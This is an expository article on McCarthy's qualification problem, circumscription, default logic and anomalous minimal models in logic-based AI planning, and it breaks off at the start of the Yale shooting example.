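# The qualification problem and elaboration tolerance as early forms of open-world planning

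## The qualification problem and the planners it was aimed at

The qualification problem arises in describing actions to a machine, because nobody can list every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. The name comes from John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who wanted programs to reason about everyday affairs in formal logic. His usual example was crossing a river in a rowboat. In *Circumscription* (1980), he wrote that this requires oars and rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars to the hull), which must be unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule for using a rowboat is unusable in practice, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". A qualification, in this sense, is any circumstance that would prevent an action or keep it from having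 its usual effect.

*Reasoning About Action II*, by Ginsberg and Smith, gives a second example from McCarthy. To start a car, someone must turn the key in the ignition, but the car also needs gas, a connected battery and sound wiring, and there must be no potato in the tailpipe.

If a programmer lists "no potato in the tailpipe" as an ordinary precondition alongside "key in the ignition", a program that acts only on what it can prove can't conclude that the car will start until it has established that the tailpipe is clear. Nothing else in its database implies this, so it has to check. It has to check again the next day, because somebody may have blocked the tailpipe overnight, and it has to do the same for the battery, the wiring and every other condition on the list. If the programmer leaves the condition out, the program will predict that a car with a blocked exhaust starts normally. People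 turn the key without thinking about the tailpipe, but they stop expecting the car to start if they see the potato. The formalism needs a condition that requires no checking until there is a reason to raise it, but that still counts once there is.

### A program that acts by deduction

The qualification problem arises within one particular plan for artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), a paper for a symposium at Teddington, England, in November 1958, set out the plan. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky calls the proposed system the "advice taker" and describes it as a way of instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The program would store most of its knowledge as sentences in a logical language. It would deduce from them that it should perform a certain act, perform it, and then decide again in the new situation.

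*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy 1977) turned this into a test for theories. In the test, a robot's observations enter its database as sentences, and any other new sentence must be a logical consequence of sentences already there. The robot emits output X whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears. If no program could reach the goal by such deductions, however fast it ran, the theory is "epistemologically inadequate" because it lacks necessary facts. McCarthy believed that most formalisms of the time failed this test.

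The notation for such theories is the situation calculus, which McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, worked out in detail. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program only ever has some facts about it. A *fluent* is a function of situations, and in practice a property that can change from one situation to the next: raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) denotes the situation that results when person p carries out action σ, starting from s. With these pieces one can write a law about opening safes:

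```
at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, safe)
    → open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, k), s))
```

If p is at a safe and has a key k that fits it, then after p opens the safe with that key, the safe is open. Being at the safe and having a key that fits are the action's preconditions, and the safe being open is its effect. A program plans by chaining such laws until it proves that the goal holds in some situation built from result terms. The actions in those terms are the plan.

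STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1971, keeps the preconditions and effects but tracks changes differently. It stores a description of the current state and gives each action three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts to delete afterwards and the facts to add. Much of the later research on planning adopted this format.

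### Rowing across, written out

Here is a river crossing as a STRIPS-style action:

```
row(p, b, x, y)      person p rows boat b from bank x to bank y
  preconditions:     rowboat(b), opposite(x, y), at(b, x),
                     in(p, b), oars-in(b)
  delete:            at(b, x)
  add:               at(b, y)
```

And here is the same thing as a law of the situation calculus:

```
rowboat(b) ∧ opposite(x, y) ∧ at(b, x, s) ∧ in(p, b, s) ∧ oars-in(b, s)
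    → at(b, y, result(p, row(b, x, y), s))
```

The law covers every person, every rowboat, every pair of opposite banks and every situation, so a single exception makes it false. A rowboat with a hole in the bottom is an exception, because it satisfies all five preconditions and still sinks. Adding "b does not leak" to the left-hand side rules out that boat, but not one that has oars and no rowlocks, one whose oars are too thick for its rowlocks, or one chained to a post. Adding a condition for each of these would make the law longer and leave fewer exceptions, but the law would still be false.

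In 1977 McCarthy did the same with a plain-English rule that things which enter a boat at one point on a shore and leave it at another will then be at the second point. He called the rule "too rigid to be true", because the boat may leak or have no oars. Amending the rule only invites a critic to demand further amendments, such as one to provide for a diesel boat whose vertical exhaust stack is, in McCarthy's example, "struck square by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk".

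For a program that acts by deduction, a false law is worse than an inaccurate one would be for an engineer. The obvious harm is a wrong prediction: the program proves that it will reach the far bank, and it sinks. But suppose that the database also contains the true law that a badly leaking boat does not reach the far bank, and that the program then observes a bad leak in this boat. It can now prove both that the boat will arrive and that it will not. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the new and correct piece of information has made the whole database useless for deciding anything. To prevent this, somebody has to go back and edit the old law. (McCarthy later made it a requirement in its own right that a theory should accept new facts without such editing, and called it elaboration tolerance.)

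STRIPS avoids the contradiction because it updates its description of the state, but, as Ginsberg and Smith observe, both STRIPS and the earlier deductive system QA3 still need every qualification written out explicitly. The textbook form of the situation calculus makes this commitment to a complete list easy to see. In their course slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) write preconditions with "if and only if". For example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if the robot is holding nothing and is next to the object, and the object is not too heavy. The "only if" half is safe enough, but the "if" half implies that nothing else could ever prevent the robot from picking up the object, which is false if the object is nailed to the floor.

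Ginsberg and Smith credit the 1977 paper with identifying the qualification problem. The name does appear there, but McCarthy and Hayes had already described the problem in 1969. They wrote out a plan for getting into conversation with someone by looking up the number in the telephone book and dialing it, and listed seven ways it could go wrong. The page may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have made the entry incorrectly, the other person may have got a telephone only recently, the system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly be incapacitated. They wrote that one could add a term to the law for each of these difficulties, but that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish".

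They proposed weakening the law to say that dialling the number of someone who is at home *normally* leads to a conversation. From this the program may infer that it *probably* will, so long as that is consistent with everything else in the database. A report that the telephone system is dead would block the inference. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". In 1977 McCarthy kept the idea of a weakened law but changed how the program would reason from it. He proposed a law that one can cross in a boat unless something prevents it, and a new rule of conjecture, circumscription, would supply the premise that nothing does.

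### The frame problem and the ramification problem

The qualification problem has two close relatives, and the three are easy to confuse because all of them concern lists that grow too long.

The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes ran into it in the telephone example. Their first premises were not enough to prove that the plan would work, because nothing in them implied that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m fluents, a theory might need as many as mn such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have largely solved the technical version.

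The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of stating all of an action's indirect effects. The rowing action above adds only the boat's new location, but rowing also moves the rower and the rower's hat and lunch to the other bank. In Ginsberg and Smith's example, a robot that moves a bookcase also moves everything on its shelves, and the bookcase may cover a heating duct in its new place.

The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that could prevent an action from succeeding.

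In 1977 McCarthy suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the second would also solve the first, but he added that nobody had fully carried out the reduction. Two examples from Ginsberg and Smith show a different connection, in which one must work out a move's indirect effects, or ramifications, before one can write its correct precondition. In their world of blocks on a floor, a block cannot move to a spot that another block occupies, so a natural precondition for a move is that the destination is vacant. If a bar connects blocks A and B like a dumbbell, this precondition forbids moving A to B's place, even though the move would work because B moves along with A and is out of the way by the time A arrives. If a third block C stands just beyond B, the move fails because B has nowhere to go.

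The other example is the potato in the car's exhaust pipe. Replacing the car's long list of preconditions with general facts about cars, such as that no engine runs with a blocked exhaust, seems economical, but it leaves open whether the car will start. The fact about exhausts implies only that the car cannot be running while the potato is in place. Perhaps starting the engine blows the potato out, in which case the potato's removal is a ramification of turning the key and the potato was never a qualification. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not keep it on the ground. They propose marking, for each action, which of the general constraints can block it. That saves a great deal of writing, because one constraint can replace many separate preconditions, but someone still has to supply the constraints and the marks.

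### Two senses of "open world"

Planning researchers say a planner works in a closed world when it makes the *closed-world assumption* that whatever the model does not state or imply is false. If the state description does not include oars-in(b), the planner concludes that there are no oars in the boat. In an "open" world this assumption fails, and it can fail in two different ways.

In the first sense, the vocabulary is fixed and some truth values are unknown. For example, the model has a term for oars in the boat, but the agent has not yet looked. The agent can manage this kind of ignorance because it can represent the question and plan to answer it. The telephone plan already does this, since the caller does not know the number and the first step is to find it out. In 1977 McCarthy gave a looser example of an experienced air traveller, who rarely asks in advance how to change flights at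 an unfamiliar airport and is confident that the information will be available when needed.

In the second sense, the model omits an object, condition or effect that matters. The agent doesn't know to look for it, since nothing in the model marks the gap. The telephone example shows how quickly the first kind of openness leads to the second, because actions that gather information have qualifications like any other action. Looking up the number is meant to resolve an unknown truth value, but the first five of the seven failures that McCarthy and Hayes list are failures of the lookup.

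Here, open-world planning means planning by an agent whose model may lack facts, objects, conditions or effects that matter to its task. This definition covers both senses, so distinguishing the cases requires three more terms.

An *unchecked condition* is one that the model lists but whose truth the agent does not know when it plans. For example, the rowing action requires oars in the boat, and an agent planning from the house does not know whether they are there.

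An *unlisted condition* is one that the model's vocabulary can express but that no rule connects to the action. Suppose the model has a predicate for leaking because a rule about boat repair uses it, but the definition of the rowing action does not. An agent using this model can have a record that the boat leaks and still predict a safe crossing.

An *inexpressible condition* is one that the model has no terms to describe. If the model's vocabulary covers only boats, oars, people and banks, the agent cannot represent or reason about a missing rowlock.

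These terms describe a condition's relation to a particular model, and that relation can change. If the model gains a word for rowlocks, the missing rowlock goes from inexpressible to unlisted. If it also gains a rule that rowing requires rowlocks, the condition becomes listed but remains unchecked until the agent looks in the boat. A mechanism may help with adding vocabulary, adding rules or making observations and not with the other two, and the later sections judge each mechanism by which kind of omission it can handle.

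Ginsberg and Smith similarly split the qualification problem into three difficulties: the language may be unable to express every qualification, there may be too many to write down, and there may be too many to check. The first two correspond to inexpressible and unlisted conditions. The third differs slightly from an unchecked condition, because they were concerned with how much computation checking takes, whereas "unchecked" here refers to what the agent knows. They addressed the second and third difficulties and expressly set aside the first.

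People can say there is "something wrong with the boat" without knowing what is wrong. In 1980, McCarthy proposed that the formal language treat these unspecified "somethings" as objects. A model that includes them can refer, in a limited way, to a missing rowlock without having a word for rowlocks.

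## How circumscription assumes that nothing prevents an action

A program has to conclude that a boat is usable before it has checked everything about the boat, and it has to withdraw that conclusion if it learns of a leak. In classical logic, learning a new fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose the program has proved "the boat is usable" from a set of facts A. Each line of the proof is a premise, an axiom, or a sentence that follows from earlier lines, so the proof is still valid after someone adds "the boat leaks" to the database. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*: if a sentence q follows from A, and B contains everything in A, then q follows from B.

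In 1980 McCarthy pointed out that adding more sentences to the theory, or another ordinary rule of inference, would not help because the system would still be monotonic. He proposed circumscription as one form of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can require withdrawing an earlier conclusion.

### The bridge and the sea monster

McCarthy used an old puzzle to argue that people already reason this way. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. The task is to get all six across. Saul Amarel had reduced each state of the puzzle to three digits, the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so that a solution is a path from 331 to 000. McCarthy asked what justifies going from the English text to those three digits.

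He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who, after some thought, suggests going half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, this person answers, "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If the poser excludes bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang onto the outside of the boat while two row. The poser gives up and reveals the solution, but the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the poser has dealt with leaks and oars, the person objects that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

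All of these suggestions are consistent with the text and with its translation into logic. One could add a sentence saying that there is no other way across and nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy thought this would be cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it. He wanted the program to conclude that there is no bridge if the facts it is given don't imply one.

Applied crudely, that rule also implies that the boat has no oars, since the text doesn't mention any, and so nobody can cross. McCarthy avoided this with his weakened law from 1977, that one can cross in a boat *unless something prevents it*. The program then assumes that nothing prevents the crossing, and therefore that the boat has oars.

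### The schema and its minimal models

To circumscribe a predicate P is to conjecture that it holds only of the things that the facts force it to hold of. Let A(P) be the facts, joined into one sentence that contains P, and let A(Φ) be the same sentence with another expression Φ in place of P throughout. The circumscription of P in A is then

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))
```

The program may replace Φ with any suitable expression in its language. The left side of the formula has two conditions. A(Φ) requires the facts to hold when Φ replaces P, and ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) requires every Φ to be a P. If both conditions hold, the formula yields that every P is a Φ. Because the Φs alone are enough to satisfy the facts, the program conjectures that there are no other Ps.

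McCarthy's smallest example has the facts isblock A ∧ isblock B ∧ isblock C. Circumscribing isblock gives

```
Φ(A) ∧ Φ(B) ∧ Φ(C)            if Φ is true of all three
∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → isblock x)        and only of blocks,
    → ∀x(isblock x → Φ(x))    then every block is a Φ
```

If we fill the blank with "x = A or x = B or x = C", then Φ(A), Φ(B) and Φ(C) are trivially true, and everything that satisfies Φ is a block because the facts list all three. The left side holds, so every block is A, B or C. If we then add the fact isblock D, the left side gains the condition Φ(D), which here means that D is identical to A, B or C. The program can't prove that, so adding the fact stops it from inferring that there are only three blocks, without anyone having to delete or edit a sentence.

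If the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block, the schema yields that either A is the only block or B is. *Circumscription and philosophy* (McCarthy, 1979) applies an earlier version of the schema to blocks. That version lacks the condition that Φ apply only to Ps, so the disjunction produces a contradiction: substituting "x = A" for Φ proves that nothing but A is a block, and substituting "x = B" proves that nothing but B is. Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes suggested the extra condition in August and September 1979. The schema also applies to more than obstacles to actions. Circumscribing "is a natural number" in the facts that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is a natural number gives essentially the usual axiom of mathematical induction.

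The same idea can be stated in terms of models, which are interpretations that make the facts true. Among models that have the same objects and agree about every predicate except P, a model is minimal if no other makes P true of strictly fewer things. For example, if the world contains A, B, C, a lamp and a table, an interpretation in which the lamp is also a block satisfies the facts, but it isn't minimal, because the facts stay true if the lamp isn't a block. McCarthy proved that every conclusion the schema yields is true in every minimal model.

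Some theories have models but no minimal one. In the 1979 notes, McCarthy tried a theory in which the "integers" have a starting point and continue forever by adding one. The whole numbers from 5 upwards satisfy this theory, but so do those from 6 upwards, from 7 upwards, and so on, so there is always a smaller set. Circumscription then implies that there are no integers, which contradicts the theory.

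Researchers still want minimal models for the reason McCarthy gave. *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (Di Stefano, Manière and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a database that lists Norway, Sweden and Denmark as Scandinavian countries and as members of NATO. In classical logic, it doesn't follow that every Scandinavian country is in NATO, because the database might omit one. The minimal models contain no other Scandinavian countries, so the conclusion follows.

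### Moving block A onto block C

McCarthy's example of an action starts from a general axiom about moving blocks:

```
∀x y s. (∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s))         if nothing prevents the move in situation s,
            → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))    then x is on y afterwards
```

Three more axioms list things that can prevent a move:

```
¬isblock x ∨ ¬isblock y      → prevents(NONBLOCK, move(x, y), s)
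¬clear(x, s) ∨ ¬clear(y, s)  → prevents(COVERED, move(x, y), s)
tooheavy x                   → prevents(weight x, move(x, y), s)
```

So one of the two things may not be a block, one may have something on top of it, or the block to be moved may be too heavy. The program wants to move A onto C in situation s0, where A is sitting on B. It takes the three preventer axioms for this particular move and circumscribes "z prevents moving A onto C in s0":

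```
  (¬isblock A ∨ ¬isblock C → Φ(NONBLOCK))          line one
∧ (¬clear(A, s0) ∨ ¬clear(C, s0) → Φ(COVERED))     line two
∧ (tooheavy A → Φ(weight A))                       line three
∧ ∀z(Φ(z) → prevents(z, move(A, C), s0))           line four
    → ∀z(prevents(z, move(A, C), s0) → Φ(z))       conclusion
```

The program is hoping that nothing prevents the move, so it fills the blank with *false*, an expression that is true of nothing. Line one becomes "if A or C is not a block, then false", which is another way of stating that both are blocks. Line two likewise becomes the statement that A and C are both clear, and line three that A is not too heavy. The fourth line holds automatically, because a false statement implies anything. The conclusion becomes "if z prevents the move, then false", or in other words, z does not prevent it. What remains is

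```
isblock A ∧ isblock C ∧ clear(A, s0) ∧ clear(C, s0) ∧ ¬tooheavy A
    → ∀z ¬prevents(z, move(A, C), s0)
```

(The 1980 text has B in place of C on the left side of this formula. That must be a slip, because A is on B, so B isn't clear and the program could never use the result.)

The program still has to establish the left side. The database states that A and C are blocks. To show that they are clear, McCarthy circumscribed a second time, on the predicate "on". The only "on" fact about s0 is that A is on B, so the program conjectures that nothing else is on anything. A block is clear if nothing is on it, so A and C are clear, provided that A, B and C are three different blocks. The database may state that A is not too heavy, or the program may conjecture this on the assumption that the facts would show it if A were. It follows that nothing prevents the move and, by the general axiom,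 that A will be on C.

In *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)*, Reiter (1982) proved that when the facts have a certain simple form, as these three axioms do, circumscribing a predicate makes its stated sufficient conditions necessary as well. The program therefore treats its three preventers as the complete list, just as a textbook precondition with "if and only if" does. But a programmer must edit the textbook precondition whenever another condition turns up. Circumscription completes whatever list the program has when it plans, so a longer list gives a different completion.

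### An obstacle without a name

The variable z in these formulas ranges over obstacles. NONBLOCK, COVERED and the weight of A are objects in the theory in the same way that the blocks are, so the logic can quantify over them. It can therefore express the following:

```
∃z prevents(z, move(A, C), s0)
```

This means that something prevents the move, without specifying what. If the program adds this statement to the facts it circumscribes, any predicate substituted for Φ must be true of at least one thing. *False* is true of nothing, so the program can no longer prove that the move will work, even if its language has no term for the obstacle.

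McCarthy challenged anyone who didn't want to treat obstacles as objects to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". If obstacles are objects, this is easy to express as "there is a z that prevents use of the boat, and z is not the leak". An ordinary list of preconditions can't express it, because each obstacle is represented as the falsity of a particular condition, such as oars-in(b), and a sentence in the theory can't refer to the falsity of a condition that isn't on the list.

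The general axiom also leaves open what happens when there is an obstacle. It implies only that the move succeeds without one. After a report of a leak, the program no longer has a reason to expect a crossing, but it can't conclude that the crossing will fail. This avoids the contradiction that a leak produced in the rigid rowing law. If the move does fail, the axiom implies that something prevented it.

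How much this helps depends on what the model is missing. One case is an *unchecked condition*, such as when the program doesn't know whether anything is on C. Circumscribing "prevents" yields only that if C is clear (and the rest of the left side holds), nothing prevents the move. The program can then look, or it can circumscribe "on", as McCarthy's example does, and assume that C is clear because it knows of no block there. The assumption spares the robot a check, but the formalism doesn't mark whether the resulting sentence, clear(C, s0), was assumed or came from a camera.

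In an example of an *unlisted condition*, the vocabulary includes glued(x) and the database contains glued(A), but no axiom connects glue with moving. McCarthy noted that circumscription leaves facts unchanged if they don't contain the circumscribed predicate. The glue therefore has no effect, and the program predicts that the move will succeed. Someone can repair this by adding one axiom, glued(x) → prevents(GLUE, move(x, y), s), without changing the others. The repair takes much less work than under the old scheme, but circumscription doesn't reveal that it is needed.

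Treating obstacles as objects makes the most difference for an *inexpressible condition*, one that the program has no terms to describe. A program with no word for rowlocks can still be told that something is wrong with the boat, and then stop relying on it. But it can't work out for itself when such an obstacle is present or plan to remove it, so the warning has to come from outside or from a failed attempt.

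### What the conjecture depends on

Circumscription can serve as a rule of inference in a puzzle because, by convention, a puzzle contains nothing beyond what the text and common sense imply. Someone who met these six people on a real river bank would treat its conclusions as hypotheses, and McCarthy didn't present them as knowledge. A program might act on its plan immediately, or a more cautious one might first look for additional facts that would change the plan.

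Whether the conclusion about block A is true depends, in McCarthy's words, on "how good the program was in finding all the relevant statements". According to the 1979 notes, a program can circumscribe any subset of its sentences, with respect to any predicate, and may first fetch more sentences from long-term memory. It then has to choose what to substitute for Φ. If the program doesn't fetch an axiom about glue from memory, the axiom has no effect on that plan, just as if nobody had written it. The 1980 paper leaves these choices, and the choice of when to take back a circumscription, to heuristics specific to each domain.

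The outcome also depends on vocabulary. McCarthy observed that one can describe the same arrangement of blocks using *on*, *above*, or heights and horizontal positions, and that the result of circumscription depends on the description. He compared this to choosing a coordinate system in physics. The programmer's choice of which predicate to minimise determines what the program assumes by default. For example, unless the facts require otherwise, minimising the predicate "broken" implies that every oar is sound, whereas minimising "sound" implies that every oar is broken.

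### From "prevents" to "abnormal"

The 1980 schema varies only the predicate it minimises and holds all others fixed, which makes it awkward for reasoning about actions. In the block example, McCarthy's derivation works only because he circumscribed the three preventer axioms and left out the general axiom about moving. With the general axiom included, Φ would also have to satisfy "if nothing is a Φ, then A ends up on C". Substituting *false* for Φ would then require first proving that A ends up on C, which is the conclusion the derivation is meant to reach.

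McCarthy (1985) removed this restriction in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of an article that appeared in 1986. The new version, formula circumscription, lets the user choose which other predicates may change while one formula is minimised. McCarthy compared it to a calculus problem in which one quantity is minimised by adjusting some variables while other parameters stay fixed.

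In the same article he replaced "prevents" and its relatives with a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". The change grew out of an argument with Marvin Minsky, who in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence again maintained that logic was unsuited to common sense. Minsky's example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone happens to think of. McCarthy began a reply in a draft, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), whose full title goes on "unless it is prevented from flying". By 1985 the axioms looked like this:

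```
¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)                 things don't fly
bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))                    birds are exceptions to that
bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)        birds fly
ostrich(x) → ab(aspect2(x))                 ostriches are exceptions to that
ostrich(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x)    ostriches don't fly
```

Ab applies to one aspect of a thing at a time because everything is abnormal in some way. A bird that is abnormal as regards flying should still count as normal as regards having feathers. If the program minimises ab while letting "flies" vary and keeping "bird" and "ostrich" fixed, it concludes that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches. If "bird" may vary too, the program can avoid abnormal things most easily by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy suggested keeping a separate "policy" database to record which predicates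 to minimise and which to vary, but he found this somewhat unsatisfactory.

Actions fit the same pattern. An object moved to location l ends up at l unless it is abnormal in a certain aspect. It is abnormal in that aspect if its top isn't clear, l isn't clear, it is too heavy, or l is its own top. A speck of dust doesn't stop a location from being clear because dust counts as "trivial", though objects are non-trivial by default. Another aspect covers the frame problem. An object stays where it is unless it is abnormal in this aspect with respect to an event, and being moved makes it abnormal. McCarthy hoped to handle both the qualification problem and the frame problem by minimising a single abnormality predicate, but the method allows anomalous models, in which abnormality is minimal but the predicted outcome is one nobody would expect.

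Unlike "prevents", the new notation can't distinguish one obstacle from several within the same aspect. One can still mention an unnamed obstacle by stating that a particular move is abnormal, and this blocks the prediction as before. But a move is either abnormal in that aspect or it isn't. With "prevents", each obstacle is a separate object, so one can state that there is another besides the leak. To do the same with ab, one would have to invent a separate aspect for every obstacle.

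McCarthy also found a case that the simplest form of the method can't settle. Suppose that things normally don't fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary. Tweety must then be an exception either to the rule about things in general or to the rule about canaries. Each option involves one abnormality, so minimising abnormality doesn't determine whether Tweety flies. The exception lines in the bird axioms above prevent such ties, but somebody has to write one for every case. McCarthy's other remedy was prioritised circumscription, which minimises some aspects before others, though he had no general way to state the priorities.

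### Default logic

Raymond Reiter developed the best-known alternative to circumscription at the same time. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. He left the facts unchanged and added rules of inference of the form "if α is derivable, and β is consistent with what the program believes, infer γ". For the boat, α is "b is a boat", while β and γ are both "b is usable". *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) explains that defaults can block one another, so the order in which a program applies them can affect what it concludes. Each stable set of beliefs it can reach is called an *extension*, and a theory with n defaults can have from zero to 2ⁿ of them. A cautious program accepts only what all the extensions have in common. McCarthy thought that default rules were less general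 than circumscription. Given a default that x is not on y unless the facts state that it is, a program can conclude of each individual block that it isn't on A, but not that there are no blocks on A. He also objected that a program has to go outside the logic to determine that a set of sentences is consistent before it can apply a default, whereas circumscription stays within the logic. The two methods handle an unlisted condition equally badly. If no rule connects glue with moving, "A is glued" is consistent with "the move succeeds", so the program concludes by default that the move succeeds.

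### The cost of assuming that nothing is wrong

In the 1985 draft, McCarthy reported that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription. He checked the bird example in a 21-step proof with EKL, an interactive theorem prover by Jussi Ketonen. EKL couldn't perform a circumscription, so McCarthy entered the result as an assumption. He also supplied the substitutions for "abnormal" and "flies".

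Automating this is hard for a mathematical reason. A sentence q follows from circumscribed facts if it is true in all their minimal models, which means that *for every* model of the facts in which q is false, *there is* a smaller model of the same facts. Ordinary propositional inference involves only the "for every" part, and the search for a smaller model adds a second layer. Problems with this two-layer structure form a class called Π₂ᵖ, at the second level of complexity theory's polynomial hierarchy. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are PI-P2-Complete*, proved that inference under propositional circumscription is as hard as any problem in that class. Thomas and Vollmer report the same complexity in default logic for deciding whether a sentence belongs to every extension.

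These results describe the worst case. Moving A onto C is much easier, because the first substitution the program would try, *false*, works. The program has more work when removing one abnormality creates another, because it then has to search through combinations. So although circumscription saves the programmer from writing every qualification into the law, and often saves the robot from checking them, the reasoning program may have to do more than it would under classical logic.

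With quantifiers the problem is undecidable in general, as it already is for classical first-order logic, so researchers have looked for restricted languages in which it can be solved. In *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Lutz and Manière (2024) allowed only predicates with one argument to be minimised, which still covers the usual abnormality predicates. Inference then remains decidable in the fragments they studied, but its complexity rises by very different amounts. If sentences may use no more than two variables, it rises moderately, from coNExp to coNExp^NP. In the guarded fragment, where an atomic formula has to restrict every quantifier, it rises from doubly exponential time to a class called Tower, whose hardest problems can't be solved in time bounded by any fixed number of nested exponentials. McCarthy's axioms for actions don't belong to any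 of these fragments as they stand, because they use function symbols such as "result", which Lutz and Manière exclude.

Databases are a more favourable case. In *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Lutz, Manière and Nolte (2023) describe circumscription as a "soft form of closing" a category, meaning that the category has no members beyond the listed ones unless consistency requires some. For DL-Lite, a family of simple languages for describing the categories in a database, they found that query time grows only polynomially with the amount of data. But Di Stefano and colleagues proved that when every predicate is minimised at once, it is undecidable whether a given category has a member in some minimal model. This holds even in EL, a language so limited that basic reasoning tasks are tractable under its ordinary semantics.

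## Why minimising abnormalities predicted the wrong failures

McCarthy's block example involves a single move, and anything that could prevent it is already there when the robot starts. A plan is usually a sequence of actions, and one action can create an obstacle to the next. A program that assumes as few exceptions as possible can then predict the wrong failure, because it can avoid an exception for the second action by assuming that the first one failed for no reason.

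### Gluing a block to the table

The computer scientist Michael Thielscher set out the standard example. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), describes a robot that can move block A onto block B or glue A to the table. Simplified to one robot, the axioms are:

```
can(move(A, B), s) ↔ on(A, table, s) ∧ clear(A, s) ∧ clear(B, s)
                     ∧ ¬ab(movable(A), s) ∧ ¬ab(gripper, s)

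can(glue(A), s)    ↔ on(A, table, s) ∧ clear(A, s) ∧ has-glue(s)
                     ∧ ¬ab(movable(A), s) ∧ ¬ab(gripper, s) ∧ ¬ab(glue, s)

can(glue(A), s)    → glued(A, result(glue(A), s))

glued(A, s)        → ab(movable(A), s)
```

The formula ab(movable(A), s) means that A is immovable in situation s for some abnormal reason, ab(gripper, s) that the gripper doesn't work, and ab(glue, s) that the glue is unusable. The program has to establish the ordinary preconditions, such as clear(A, s), but it assumes the abnormalities are absent by circumscribing ab and letting all the other predicates vary.

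In the initial situation S0, A is on the table, A and B are both clear, and the robot has glue. Let S1 be the situation after the robot tries to glue A down. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong in S0, so we would expect three predictions:

1. In S0, the robot can move A onto B.
2. In S0, the robot can glue A to the table.
3. In S1, the robot can't move A onto B.

None of them follows, because the axioms allow an interpretation in which A is immovable in S0 for no reason and nothing else is abnormal in any situation. The robot then can't move A in S0, by the first axiom, or glue it, by the second. The third axiom covers only successful gluing, so it implies nothing about S1. A can therefore be movable in S1, and the robot can put it on B after failing to glue it down.

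Absurd as it is, the model is minimal. A model with strictly fewer abnormalities would have to contain none at all. But if nothing is abnormal in S0, the gluing works, A is stuck to the table in S1, and the fourth axiom makes A abnormal there. So every model contains at least one abnormality. The expected model has ab(movable(A), S1) and the unwanted one has ab(movable(A), S0). Neither set includes the other, so circumscription gives no reason to prefer either. A faulty gripper or unusable glue in S0 would also stop the gluing, which gives two more minimal models:

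| The only abnormality | Can move A in S0 | Can glue A in S0 | Can move A in S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable in S1 (expected) | yes | yes | no |
| A is immovable in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The gripper is faulty in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The glue is unusable in S0 | yes | no | yes |

Circumscription allows only conclusions that hold in every minimal model, and no column has "yes" in every row. The program therefore can't conclude that any of these actions will work, which, as Thielscher puts it, leaves the robot "paralyzed".

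This problem arises even if the robot has no plan to use the glue. Thielscher shows that with only the first and last axioms, the program concludes that the robot can move A in S0. It no longer reaches that conclusion when someone adds the two axioms about gluing. S1 is a situation in every model, whether or not the robot ever brings it about, so an abnormality in S1 counts as much as one in S0. McCarthy had wanted new facts to be able to overturn old conclusions, but only if they gave a reason to doubt them.

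Thielscher credits the discovery of these anomalous models to Lifschitz's *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987). According to McCarthy's *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), Lifschitz was already working on something close to this discovery in January 1986. He had devised a new form of circumscription for a blocks-world example, which McCarthy called "rather similar" to one about a gun that had just come from Yale.

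### The gun that unloads itself

The example from Yale concerns the frame problem. McCarthy had proposed that a fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this with four axioms:

```
holds(alive, S0)
holds(loaded, result(load, s))
holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
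holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

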